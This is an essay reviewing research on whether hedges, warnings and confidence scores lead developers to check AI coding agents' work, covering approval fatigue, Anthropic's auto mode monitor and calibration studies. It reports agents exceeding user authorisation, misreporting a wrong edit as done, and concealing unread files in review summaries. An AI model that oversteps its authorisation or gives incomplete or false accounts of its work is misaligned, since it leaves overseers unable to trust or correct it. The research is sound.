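If familiarity, false alarms and busyness always made people ignore warnings, people would click through nearly all of the ones they see online. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from Firefox and Chrome to study how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in ordinary use. The warnings were about sites that spread malicious software (malware), phishing sites that try to trick people into giving up information, and sites whose security certificate the browser could not verify. The table shows how often people clicked through to the site.

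| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People turned back most of the time at every type of warning except Chrome's certificate warning. These differences roughly fit the cry-wolf effect. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list that was almost never wrong, but certificate warnings often appeared because the owner of a harmless site had set it up badly.

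The large gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings comes partly from how the rates are counted. By default, Firefox remembered a person's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site with a certificate problem and visits another nine times, which produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked access to some important sites when they had bad certificates, so its figures exclude warnings that people would have been especially likely to heed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this exclusion could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Chrome's extra warnings may also have made its users pay less attention to each one.

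The researchers found signs of warning fatigue within Chrome. Certificates from an issuer that the browser didn't trust caused 56% of certificate warnings, and people clicked through 81.8% of these, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 17.6% of the warnings, and people clicked through only 57.4% of them and took longer to do so. This is consistent with fatigue, but the two warnings differ in more than frequency. A site with an untrusted issuer triggers the same warning on every visit, so people come to expect it, whereas an expired certificate on a site that used to work may surprise them.

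People pressed "Help me understand" for more information on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings before they decided what to do. Someone who heeds a browser warning usually leaves the site, which is similar to discarding an agent's change without opening a file. The low click-through rates for malware and phishing warnings therefore show that warnings can continue to influence what people do, but not that people investigate them.

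### Approval prompts in coding agents

Of these signals, approval prompts in coding agents are the closest to the developer's situation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a higher approval rate of 97%.

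Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Researchers can only test whether people notice dangerous commands by showing them some.

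Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

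Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions. It blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode caught 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers caught six that auto mode allowed. Another 110 got past both.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce such a decline, and so would the cry-wolf effect, since the earlier prompts had given testers no reason for concern. But repetition during the session can't be the main reason they approved so many dangerous commands, because about 83% approved the dangerous command even near the start. They may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve" in their own work, or wanted to get on with the task. Automation bias may also have contributed.

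The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to see it late, some of the decline would come from which testers saw it late rather than from the effect of earlier prompts on them.

The testers may have been less cautious than they would be at work, since none of their own code or data was at risk. Browser researchers have had the same problem. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 80% of Firefox users clicked through a certificate warning on their bank's website. In an exit survey, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In everyday use, people clicked through a similar Firefox warning only 33% of the time. If Anthropic's testers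 behaved in the same way, real developers would do better than 13.6%, but the browser figures can't be used to reliably estimate how much better.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and told customers that users of auto mode at companies submitted about 25% more code changes for review. The 89% figure is also incomplete, because a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier post partly fills this gap with an evaluation in which auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic conceded that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

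The independent developer Simon Willison found it easy to believe that an automated check is safer than constantly asking people to approve actions. He was more cautious about Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads, and wanted it independently confirmed.

Even if the study's figures carried over exactly to real work, they would be weak evidence of how people respond to hedges. Claude Code's permission prompts don't express doubt, and the testers saw the dangerous command in the same kind of prompt as the previous 50, with no sign that it deserved more attention. A message such as "I'm not sure this table is unused; may I delete it?" would give them a reason to stop. It might work much better, or it might become just as easy to ignore once people had seen it dozens of times.

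### What the rejected plans show

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more often. The difference does show that a general habit of clicking "yes" isn't the only problem, because users would then approve nearly all the plans too.

Anthropic's figures don't show why people treat plans differently. A plan is usually longer than a permission request and easier to read than a shell command. It also describes work the agent hasn't done yet, so changing it takes little effort. People can reject a plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention a requirement, without finding an error or looking at any code. Many plans may also need changes, in which case a higher rejection rate is appropriate even if people read plans and commands equally carefully.

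A better test would follow the tester study by planting a serious flaw in some plans and comparing how often people rejected the flawed plans and the sound ones. If people rejected 39% of both, they would be no better than chance at finding bad plans. Researchers could also vary how often plans appear, to find out whether people pay more attention to them because they are less frequent.

### Warnings that hold attention

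Defenders of warnings argue that these results count mainly against warnings that are frequent, vague and unchanging. The evidence partly supports this. In the app-store experiment, changing the warning's appearance still made a clear difference after three weeks, although a developer may work with an agent for much longer.

Some direct evidence also supports making warnings rarer. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2014) varied how often people saw a message before its content changed. When people saw the message more often, the proportion who noticed the change at once fell to about a third. The overnight recovery in the brain-scanning study also supports this, since it suggests that people pay more attention after time away from a warning.

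The evidence for specific warnings is weaker. Chrome named the certificate problem in the main text of its warning, and click-through rates differed by 24 percentage points between the most and least ignored problems. Firefox listed the problem in a second dialog box, where people went ahead about 80% to 88% of the time, whichever common problem it listed. Akhawe and Felt suggest that moving the details to the main warning might help Firefox users. But people who reached the second box had already clicked past the main warning, so most had probably made up their minds.

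Holding people's attention also isn't enough to make them check well. The students in the app-store experiment knew which permissions to refuse, so they only had to notice one. A developer who notices a hedge about the retry timer still has to find out whether the timer is wrong. If such hedges are usually unwarranted, a new colour or animation may only draw her attention to more false alarms, and she could learn to ignore the new version too. If the agent hedges less often, it must leave some doubtful claims unhedged, and people tend to read a plain statement as a confident one.

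Hedges may have an advantage over pop-up warnings, because an agent can write a new sentence for each doubt and name the part of the work in question. "I couldn't reproduce the double charge with a saved card" is less likely to look familiar than a fixed warning. But agents also repeat themselves. If "I did not run the integration tests" appears at the bottom of every summary, the developer may stop noticing it, even though it is true each time and identifies exactly what she should check.

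## The view that stated doubt changes acceptance more than checking

A developer can accept or reject an AI agent's work because the agent expressed doubt about it, without checking anything.

A reviewer may rely on the agent's account of its own confidence instead of the evidence. If the summary marks 12 files "high confidence" and two "low confidence", she might find the marks sensible and merge without opening a file. Doubt about one thing may also lower her trust in everything, so that she rejects good work along with bad.

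Researchers can look for substitution and blanket discounting in different data. Substitution should reduce clicks, searches or test runs, whether or not acceptance changes. Blanket discounting should lower acceptance of correct and incorrect output by similar amounts.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight chatbot users mock-ups of confidence labels. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to check the answer herself. Another expected the labels to help him decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is how supporters of the first view hope people will use them. Eight interviews are too few to show which reading is more common. Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, but it measured people's opinions of an answer, not whether they checked it. Confidence labels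 and sources changed those opinions slightly, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

### Doubt shown per answer, per step and per word

The most direct evidence of substitution comes from the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. None of its 192 participants worked in medicine, and nearly all had a degree. They answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch, with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of those prepared answers were wrong.

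A quarter of the participants saw the answers with no sign of doubt. The others saw the same answers with one of three displays:

- The per-answer display was a bar with a single uncertainty score, which the model had estimated for itself.
- The per-step display was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score.
- The per-word display shaded words in red if the model had given them a low probability when writing the answer. People could adjust how much shading they saw.

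| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| Per answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Per step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Per word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

None of the displays reliably changed people's accuracy. The per-word display significantly raised overall agreement, from 67.4% to 73.0%, with a rise of about six points for right and wrong answers alike. Showing doubt therefore made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, which is the opposite of blanket discounting.

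Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people about particular parts of an answer. When a few words are red, readers may assume the rest has been checked. But the shading only reflects the probability the model assigned to each word, and a model can assign high probability to every word of a false sentence. A coding agent that highlights three doubtful lines in a long change might likewise make the unmarked lines look safer than they are.

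*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar kind of reassurance in an experiment on used-car prices. The researchers gave 240 people advice from an AI that combined a car's photos with its specifications. Some people also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. People followed the advice more when they could see that the sources agreed, even when the advice was wrong. Seeing the sources disagree did not change their decisions. Ignoring the disagreement did no harm here, because the advice was just as accurate when the sources disagreed, but participants were not shown this.

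### Fewer links and searches

The per-step display reduced checking but barely changed how often people agreed with the AI. People who saw it had 58% lower odds of clicking a link than people who saw no display (odds ratio 0.42), and they searched the web less. When asked what they had based their answers on, they named the AI's answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% without a display. Their overall agreement with the AI was 66.9%, compared with 67.4% without a display. Neither of the other displays significantly reduced clicks or searches.

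The size of the drop in checking is unclear because the published figures conflict. The paper's text gives click rates of 31.8% with the diagram and 55.7% without a display. But it also gives the diagram group's rates as 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which can't average to 31.8%. The results table instead has 20.2% and 36.6%, which come closer. One range in the table exceeds 100%, so some figures may count clicks per question rather than the share of questions with a click. The appendix has no click data that would resolve the conflict.

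A smaller problem is that the odds ratio for searches doesn't match the percentages. Searches fell from 34.2% of questions to 24.7%, which implies an odds ratio of roughly 0.63, but the paper reports 0.81. The direction of both effects is more certain than their size, because people's own reports agree with the logs. With the diagram, people reported using a web search for 29.1% of right answers and 38.5% of wrong ones, compared with 48.3% and 57.0% without a display.

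The drop in checking could still be due to chance. The researchers compared three displays with no display on about ten measures. At the usual 5% threshold, thirty comparisons would produce one or two significant differences even if the displays had no effect. The result is worth replicating before designers rely on it.

If the drop is real, substitution is a reasonable explanation, and Villavicencio and colleagues favour it. In the survey afterwards, 12 people who saw the diagram said they had not verified the answers, compared with five who saw the per-answer score and four who saw the shaded words. One participant who saw the diagram explained that the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

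However, that comment is about information rather than doubt. The diagram showed arguments for and against each answer along with uncertainty scores, and no group saw the arguments without the scores. People may have skipped the links because they had already read what looked like a balanced discussion. People also took about as long per question with the diagram as without it, so reading it may have taken up time that others spent on sources.

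Research on AI explanations makes this view more plausible. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI answers about a document were true. Some had only the document, while others also had passages retrieved from it or an explanation written by a language model. Both the passages and the explanation made people more efficient without making them less accurate overall. But people relied on the AI less when they had the passages and more when they had the explanation, and relying on the explanation led them to miss errors.

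*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern. People who used the AI's explanations reported relying on the AI more, and those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is a correlation, so it may only mean that people who already trust an AI are content to read its explanations. Asisof and colleagues found the opposite, that people who checked through an agent's explanations trusted and relied on it less than people who checked sources did. So the evidence doesn't show that reading an AI's explanations always makes people trust it more.

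### Discounting right and wrong advice alike

The best test of blanket discounting compares how a signal changes people's use of right advice with how it changes their use of wrong advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, made this comparison with 400 people and two tasks. One task was answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the other was estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar.

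People answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged, a second saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. A fourth saw an argument or calculation that stopped short of the AI's answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

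| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting seems to have made people discount the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. It cut the use of wrong advice by 18 points and the use of right advice by 14. Only the first change was statistically significant, so the real drop in the use of right advice may be smaller than 14 points. On the jar task, highlighting cut the share of people who adopted the AI's estimate outright from 47% to 30% when the estimate was better than their own, and from 32% to 23% when it was not.

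The people who saw highlighting also spent relatively longer on the advice, so they were not simply dismissing it. But on the logic questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it unchanged did. Both Bo and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues based the highlighting on word probabilities, but it raised acceptance in one experiment and lowered it in the other. The experiments used different tasks and procedures. People who have already committed to an answer may treat red words as a reason to keep it, while people without an answer may look at the words that aren't red.

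On the logic questions, however, the disclaimer led people to use less wrong advice without using less right advice. It was the only change that significantly improved the ratio between the two. The same sentence appeared under every answer, so people must have read the reasoning more critically, which supports the view that stated doubt makes people careful. But this result comes from only two logic questions and fewer than 200 judgments per group, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve results on the jar task.

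Leaving the answer implicit makes advice harder to use, though it doesn't state doubt. When advice on the jar task did this, the share of people who moved at all towards a better estimate fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards a worse one fell from 85% to 57%. Some people seem to have ignored the advice rather than do the arithmetic.

These results don't show how the signals would affect checking, because Bo and colleagues asked people not to consult outside sources. People could only reread the advice and decide whether they believed it, so any effect of doubt had to appear as a change in acceptance.

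Results from other experiments differ on how selective people are. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) found that people relied less on an AI's predictions when they saw a statement of uncertainty. The drop was larger when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data than when it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. The lower average could mean that people discounted all predictions or that they carefully rejected wrong ones. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), by contrast, people who saw the AI's confidence became more likely to follow the AI when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. This improvement occurred between two phases of the experiment, so practice may have contributed.

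### Good confidence scores and unchanged decisions

People can also respond to doubt selectively, as designers intend, and still make no better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 participants to predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each, such as age and occupation. After making their own prediction, participants could keep it or use the AI's. Some also saw how often the AI was right about similar individuals, such as "8 times out of 10". The researchers confirmed that these numbers closely matched the AI's real accuracy.

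When the AI was more than 80% confident, people who could see its confidence scores switched to its prediction much more often than those who couldn't. At lower confidence, the scores made little difference. Without scores, people switched at about the same rate however confident the AI was. But seeing the scores did not make people's final predictions significantly more accurate.

This is probably because the AI and the people found the same cases hard. On their own, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When the AI was unsure, people had no better prediction of their own to use. The scores could also improve few decisions when the AI was sure, because people usually agreed with it already. The same limit applied in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

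The study had only nine people in each of its eight versions, and half the participants had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it. The study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

### Were the scores to blame?

Defenders of stated doubt can reply that the confidence scores shown were too poor to help people much, a possibility Villavicencio and colleagues raise themselves. They did not calibrate the model's scores because they wanted to reproduce what current systems show, and they note that such scores are often overconfident.

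Their data can test this reply for the per-answer display. In the appendix screenshots, the four wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of the right answers have scores of 52%, 21% and 7%. Pairing each wrong answer with each of these right answers gives 12 pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of them, an AUC of 0.92. Even if the fourth right answer had the highest uncertainty of all, the AUC would be 0.69, well above chance.

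The scores contained useful information, but people seem to have made little use of it. Someone who rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have been right on five or six of the eight questions (62.5% to 75%), while people who saw the scores were right 61.7% of the time. Eight answers are far too few to judge the model's scores in general, but these were the scores participants saw.

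Their comments suggest some reasons. One did not understand how the AI had determined its certainty, and another thought the stated certainty didn't always match the quality of the answers. Some may have misread "Uncertainty: 87%" as a high score, though the experiment didn't test for this. Others did respond by checking more carefully, including one who said that at around 50%, "I had to really dig". People in this group reported searching the web more often when the answer was wrong (51.2%) than when it was right (39.7%), but this didn't lead to better answers.

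Poor scores may still explain the results for the other two displays, but they can't explain why accuracy failed to improve in the census experiment, where the scores were well calibrated. It matters a great deal whether an agent hedges on the answers it actually gets wrong, but even when it does, people won't necessarily use those hedges well.

### Were the questions too hard?

Another reply is that lay people couldn't have settled the medical questions even if they had checked. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and think the difficulty may have hidden the benefits of checking. Their experiment can't test this because it had no experts and no easier questions.

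Other evidence is mixed. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people without AI, most of whom searched the web, answered about three quarters of similar questions correctly. This suggests that a search can settle many such questions, at least for someone who hasn't first seen a persuasive wrong answer.

Experts may also use stated doubt better. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations with no, moderate or high levels of uncertainty information. Participants given moderate or high levels understood the AI's abilities more accurately, which helped them rely on it appropriately. A developer reviewing code in her own project is more like these participants than like a lay person judging drug approvals. But appropriate reliance means accepting the right recommendations,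 so the result doesn't show that experts examined the evidence more closely.

### Is less checking sometimes reasonable?

Less checking isn't always a problem. If an agent's uncertainty flags reliably separated faulty files from correct ones, the developer would be right to spend her time on the flagged files and skip most of the others. An experiment that counted her clicks would record less checking, even though she was reviewing the change better.

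The searches in the per-step group partly fit this reply. People who saw the diagram searched on 33.9% of wrong answers and 15.7% of right ones. Those who saw no display searched on 34.2% of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. The diagram therefore seems to have reduced searching mainly when the answer was right and searching was least needed.

But better-aimed searches did not help people catch errors. People accepted 51.9% of the wrong answers with the diagram and 51.7% without it, and they didn't save any time. The diagram may have adequately replaced the searches people skipped, or those searches may never have helped much.

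An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some people the same diagram with its uncertainty scores shuffled. If they checked as little as people who saw the real scores, the scores' accuracy couldn't justify the drop in checking. A third group could see the arguments without scores, to test whether the stated doubt contributes to the drop. Researchers could run the same experiment for coding agents, using confidence marks on the files in a change, and record which files people opened and which planted bugs they merged.

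## Whether the flags fall on the real errors

If confidence scores were shuffled among the files, they would flag sound and faulty files alike, and a developer who followed them would gain nothing. The accuracy of an agent's real hedges and scores is somewhere between random and perfect, and much of the disagreement between the three views depends on how accurate they are. If the retry timer the agent hedged about is much more likely to be broken than the rest of the change, the developer should look there first. If it nearly always turns out to be fine, she has good reason to stop reading such hedges.

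### The arithmetic of flag precision

Flag precision depends on three numbers: the share of the work that is faulty (e), the share of faulty items with a flag (h) and the share of correct items with a flag (f). Faulty items with a flag make up e × h of all the work, and correct items with a flag make up (1 − e) × f. This gives:

precision = eh / (eh + (1 − e)f)

Similarly, the share of unflagged items that are faulty is e(1 − h) / (e(1 − h) + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

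Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, of which 10 are faulty. The table compares two flags using illustrative rates. Both mark 60% of the faulty changes, but the weak flag also marks 45% of the correct ones, while the sharp flag marks only 5%.

| | Weak flag | Sharp flag |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes flagged (of 10) | 6 | 6 |
| Correct changes flagged (of 90) | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| All changes flagged | 46.5 | 10.5 |
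| Flag precision | 13% | 57% |
| Share of unflagged changes that are faulty | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| Flagged changes per fault | 7.75 | 1.75 |

If the developer checks every flagged change and never misses a fault in the changes she checks, she finds the same six faults with either flag. But with the weak flag, she has to check nearly half of all the changes. Picking changes at random would take about ten checks per fault, so the weak flag saves her less than a quarter of that effort.

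The ratio h/f, called the likelihood ratio, makes it easier to compare flags across tasks with different error rates. Before she sees a flag, the odds that a change is faulty are 1 to 9. The weak flag multiplies these odds by 1.33 and the sharp flag by 12. Many studies report only an AUC. If the scores for right and wrong work follow two bell curves of equal width, the weak flag corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61 and the sharp flag to about 0.91.

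Both flags miss four faulty changes, and people may not notice these on their own. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with a coding agent on tasks that contained "silent" defects. They failed to fix the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence in the final solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed it.

### An experiment that varied the aim

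*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley) tests whether the same hedge works differently depending on where it falls. The study uses recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one from 24 similar pieces, places it and replies. The person can't see the AI's board, so they have to rely on its message, much as the developer relies on a summary.

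The researchers asked 210 people in the United Kingdom to take the person's place. For each reply, participants estimated how likely the AI was to have chosen the right piece and rated how confident it sounded. They also said whether they would carry on, undo the move, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

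Each participant saw one of five versions. The first used the AI's original message, which was often vague and sometimes only repeated the person's words. The second added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. The third also added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which the researchers could do only because they knew the answers. The fourth used the model's own uncertainty to choose which moves got the same hedge. The fifth used the original message but showed the board.

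| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Discrimination | How confident the AI sounded (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points | 85.5 |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points | 85.7 |
| Description, hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points | 58.5 |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points | 56.6 |
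| Original message, board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points | 83.3 |

Much of the effect came from the description, which cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones almost unchanged. The description expressed no doubt, and the AI sounded just as confident, but people could compare the description with what they had asked for. Similarly, a summary that names the exact setting the agent changed might help the developer notice a mistake that the agent hasn't detected.

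Adding hedges to known errors cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, and people then judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. The extra gain in telling right moves from wrong ones, about 16 points, is less certain than the gain from the description, because it was statistically significant under the looser correction for multiple comparisons but not under the stricter one.

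The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did much worse. The researchers had the model estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its estimates were spread over many pieces. People who saw these hedges accepted 49% of the hedged right moves, while people who saw the same moves with only a description accepted 87%. The gap was smaller for hedged wrong moves, at 41% and 57%. People seem to have discounted hedged moves whether they were right or wrong. But the groups were small, and the differences between this version and the description alone could be due to chance.

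Of the 42 moves that received these hedges, 29 were wrong, a precision of 69%. Hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so the higher precision doesn't make these hedges better than the sharp flag. Their likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, close to the weak flag's. If 10% of moves had been wrong, the same ratio would have given a precision of about 12%.

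Poorly placed hedges also do more harm when most of the work is good. Suppose 90 of 100 moves were right and people accepted right and wrong moves at the rates in the table. Adding the hedges the model placed to the description would make people reject about 17 more right moves and less than one more wrong move.

The participants only said what they would do. Their choices didn't affect the game, and they couldn't look anything up. Rejecting a move and asking the AI to verify it were both counted as not accepting it. The experiment therefore shows that the placement of hedges affects which work people say they would accept, but it doesn't show whether that placement leads them to check the work.

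### Errors that models don't doubt

The researchers also tested how well uncertainty tracked errors in GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Hedging the more uncertain half of the placements would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong ones and 41% to 48% of the right ones. The weak flag's rates are therefore realistic, at least for this puzzle.

The models' uncertainty tracked some kinds of error better than others. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, the error rate rose from 0% to 77% and the models' uncertainty roughly doubled. When they added similar-looking pieces, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but uncertainty barely changed. The models often switched to one of the similar pieces and were about as confident as before.

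Coding agents make mistakes that resemble the second kind. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, a user wanted a card in the interface to show the reason for an error. The agent edited a list on the settings page instead, then reported that the reason would appear in the requested card. If a model confuses two similar parts of a program as confidently as GPT-4.1 confused two puzzle pieces, it won't warn the developer that it may be wrong. It is more likely to express uncertainty when her request was unclear.

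### Coding agents' forecasts of their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked coding agents to forecast their own success. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. The average task required changes to 107 lines in about four files. Separate runs of the same model then estimated the chance of success, using what was known before the work began, partway through it or after it ended. These runs could read the code but not execute it.

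| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average forecast three quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC after the work, when told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

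All three models were overconfident before they started, with Gemini forecasting a 99% chance of success on average. The forecasts usually fell partway through, but by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. By the three-quarter mark, Claude's average forecast was below its actual success rate. An agent that expresses growing doubt as it works may therefore be no more likely to fail than one that doesn't.

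Forecasts made after the work was finished separated successes from failures no better than forecasts made before it, and possibly worse. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUC could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking change makes the model more confident. In one case, a model gave a task a 45% chance of success because it might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong. After seeing the finished code, the same model put the chance at 82%, but the code failed.

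Telling the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. In ordinary reviews, a rule that flagged any change given less than a 70% chance of working would have caught 28% of the failed changes. With the bug-finding instruction, it would have caught 55%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, confidence fell by about the same amount for working and failed changes, so the rule would have flagged more changes without getting better at telling the two apart. For the other two models, confidence fell further for failed changes, although the difference could be due to chance.

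The bug-finding reviews sometimes produced an explanation, which was more useful than a number. An ordinary review gave one small change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding review gave it 25%, with the explanation that a later step in the program would drop the new field, and the change did fail. The developer could check the explanation by opening the function named in it.

These results don't reliably show how often current agents succeed, because the tasks were hard and newer models have replaced all three. An agent that runs its own tests may also judge its work better than these read-only reviewers did. But *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) found the same overconfidence with all three methods it tested. It concluded that the scores could help rank an agent's actions but that people shouldn't read them as probabilities.

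The probabilities a model assigns to each word or symbol as it writes code don't reliably separate working code from faulty code either. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), CodeLlama, an older open model, gave its output an average probability of 0.962 in programs that passed their tests and 0.956 in programs that failed. For the least certain tenth of each program, the gap was wider, at 0.703 and 0.651, but the two groups still overlapped heavily.

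### What recalibration can fix

Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts almost eliminated their calibration error, but the same changes still ranked lowest.

*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested recalibration on 24.8 million code suggestions shown to programmers between January and July 2025. The suggestions came from a small JetBrains model that completes code as people type. The researchers converted the model's raw confidence into a probability and compared it with whether the programmer kept the suggestion. Programmers kept 26% of the suggestions.

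Recalibration cut the average gap between confidence and acceptance from 0.301 to 0.092. The researchers also tested whether the scores had become useful predictions by calculating the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting 26% would score 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.192. The recalibrated scores got 0.195, which is much better than the raw scores' 0.300 but slightly worse than that fixed prediction.

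Adjusting the scores to each programmer helped a little. The average Brier score was then about 2% better than that of a simple forecast based on past acceptance, with slightly larger gains for the most active users.

This analysis is weak evidence about whether the code was correct, because a programmer may reject a correct suggestion when she meant to write something else. It also covers completions of only a few lines, which are much simpler than a 14-file change. But the results show that scores can become much better calibrated and still be almost useless for choosing what to inspect.

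Training can improve how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents built on small open models, which searched Wikipedia to answer factual questions. With one of these models, rescaling the confidence scores cut calibration error from 0.518 to 0.151 but left the AUC near chance, at 0.538. The researchers then trained the model with a reward that gave confident answers a larger gain if they were right and a larger loss if they were wrong. This produced an AUC of 0.712, compared with 0.552 after ordinary training, and accuracy stayed about the same.

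Under the bell-curve assumption, with an AUC of 0.712, a flag that caught 60% of the errors would also mark about 30% of the correct answers. If 10% of the answers were wrong, about 18% of the flagged answers would be errors, a higher share than with the weak flag but a much lower share than with the sharp one. Other researchers are trying to do without stated confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), for example, describes a method that predicts an agent's success on coding tasks from the model's internal activity.

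### Agents in late 2026

Newer agents still often leave out caveats that would matter to the user. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (September 2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review and asked them to report what their review had covered. The models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It disclosed this in only 152 of those runs, or 19.6%. The disclosure rate ranged from 4% for one version of GPT-5.6 to 41% for Opus 5.

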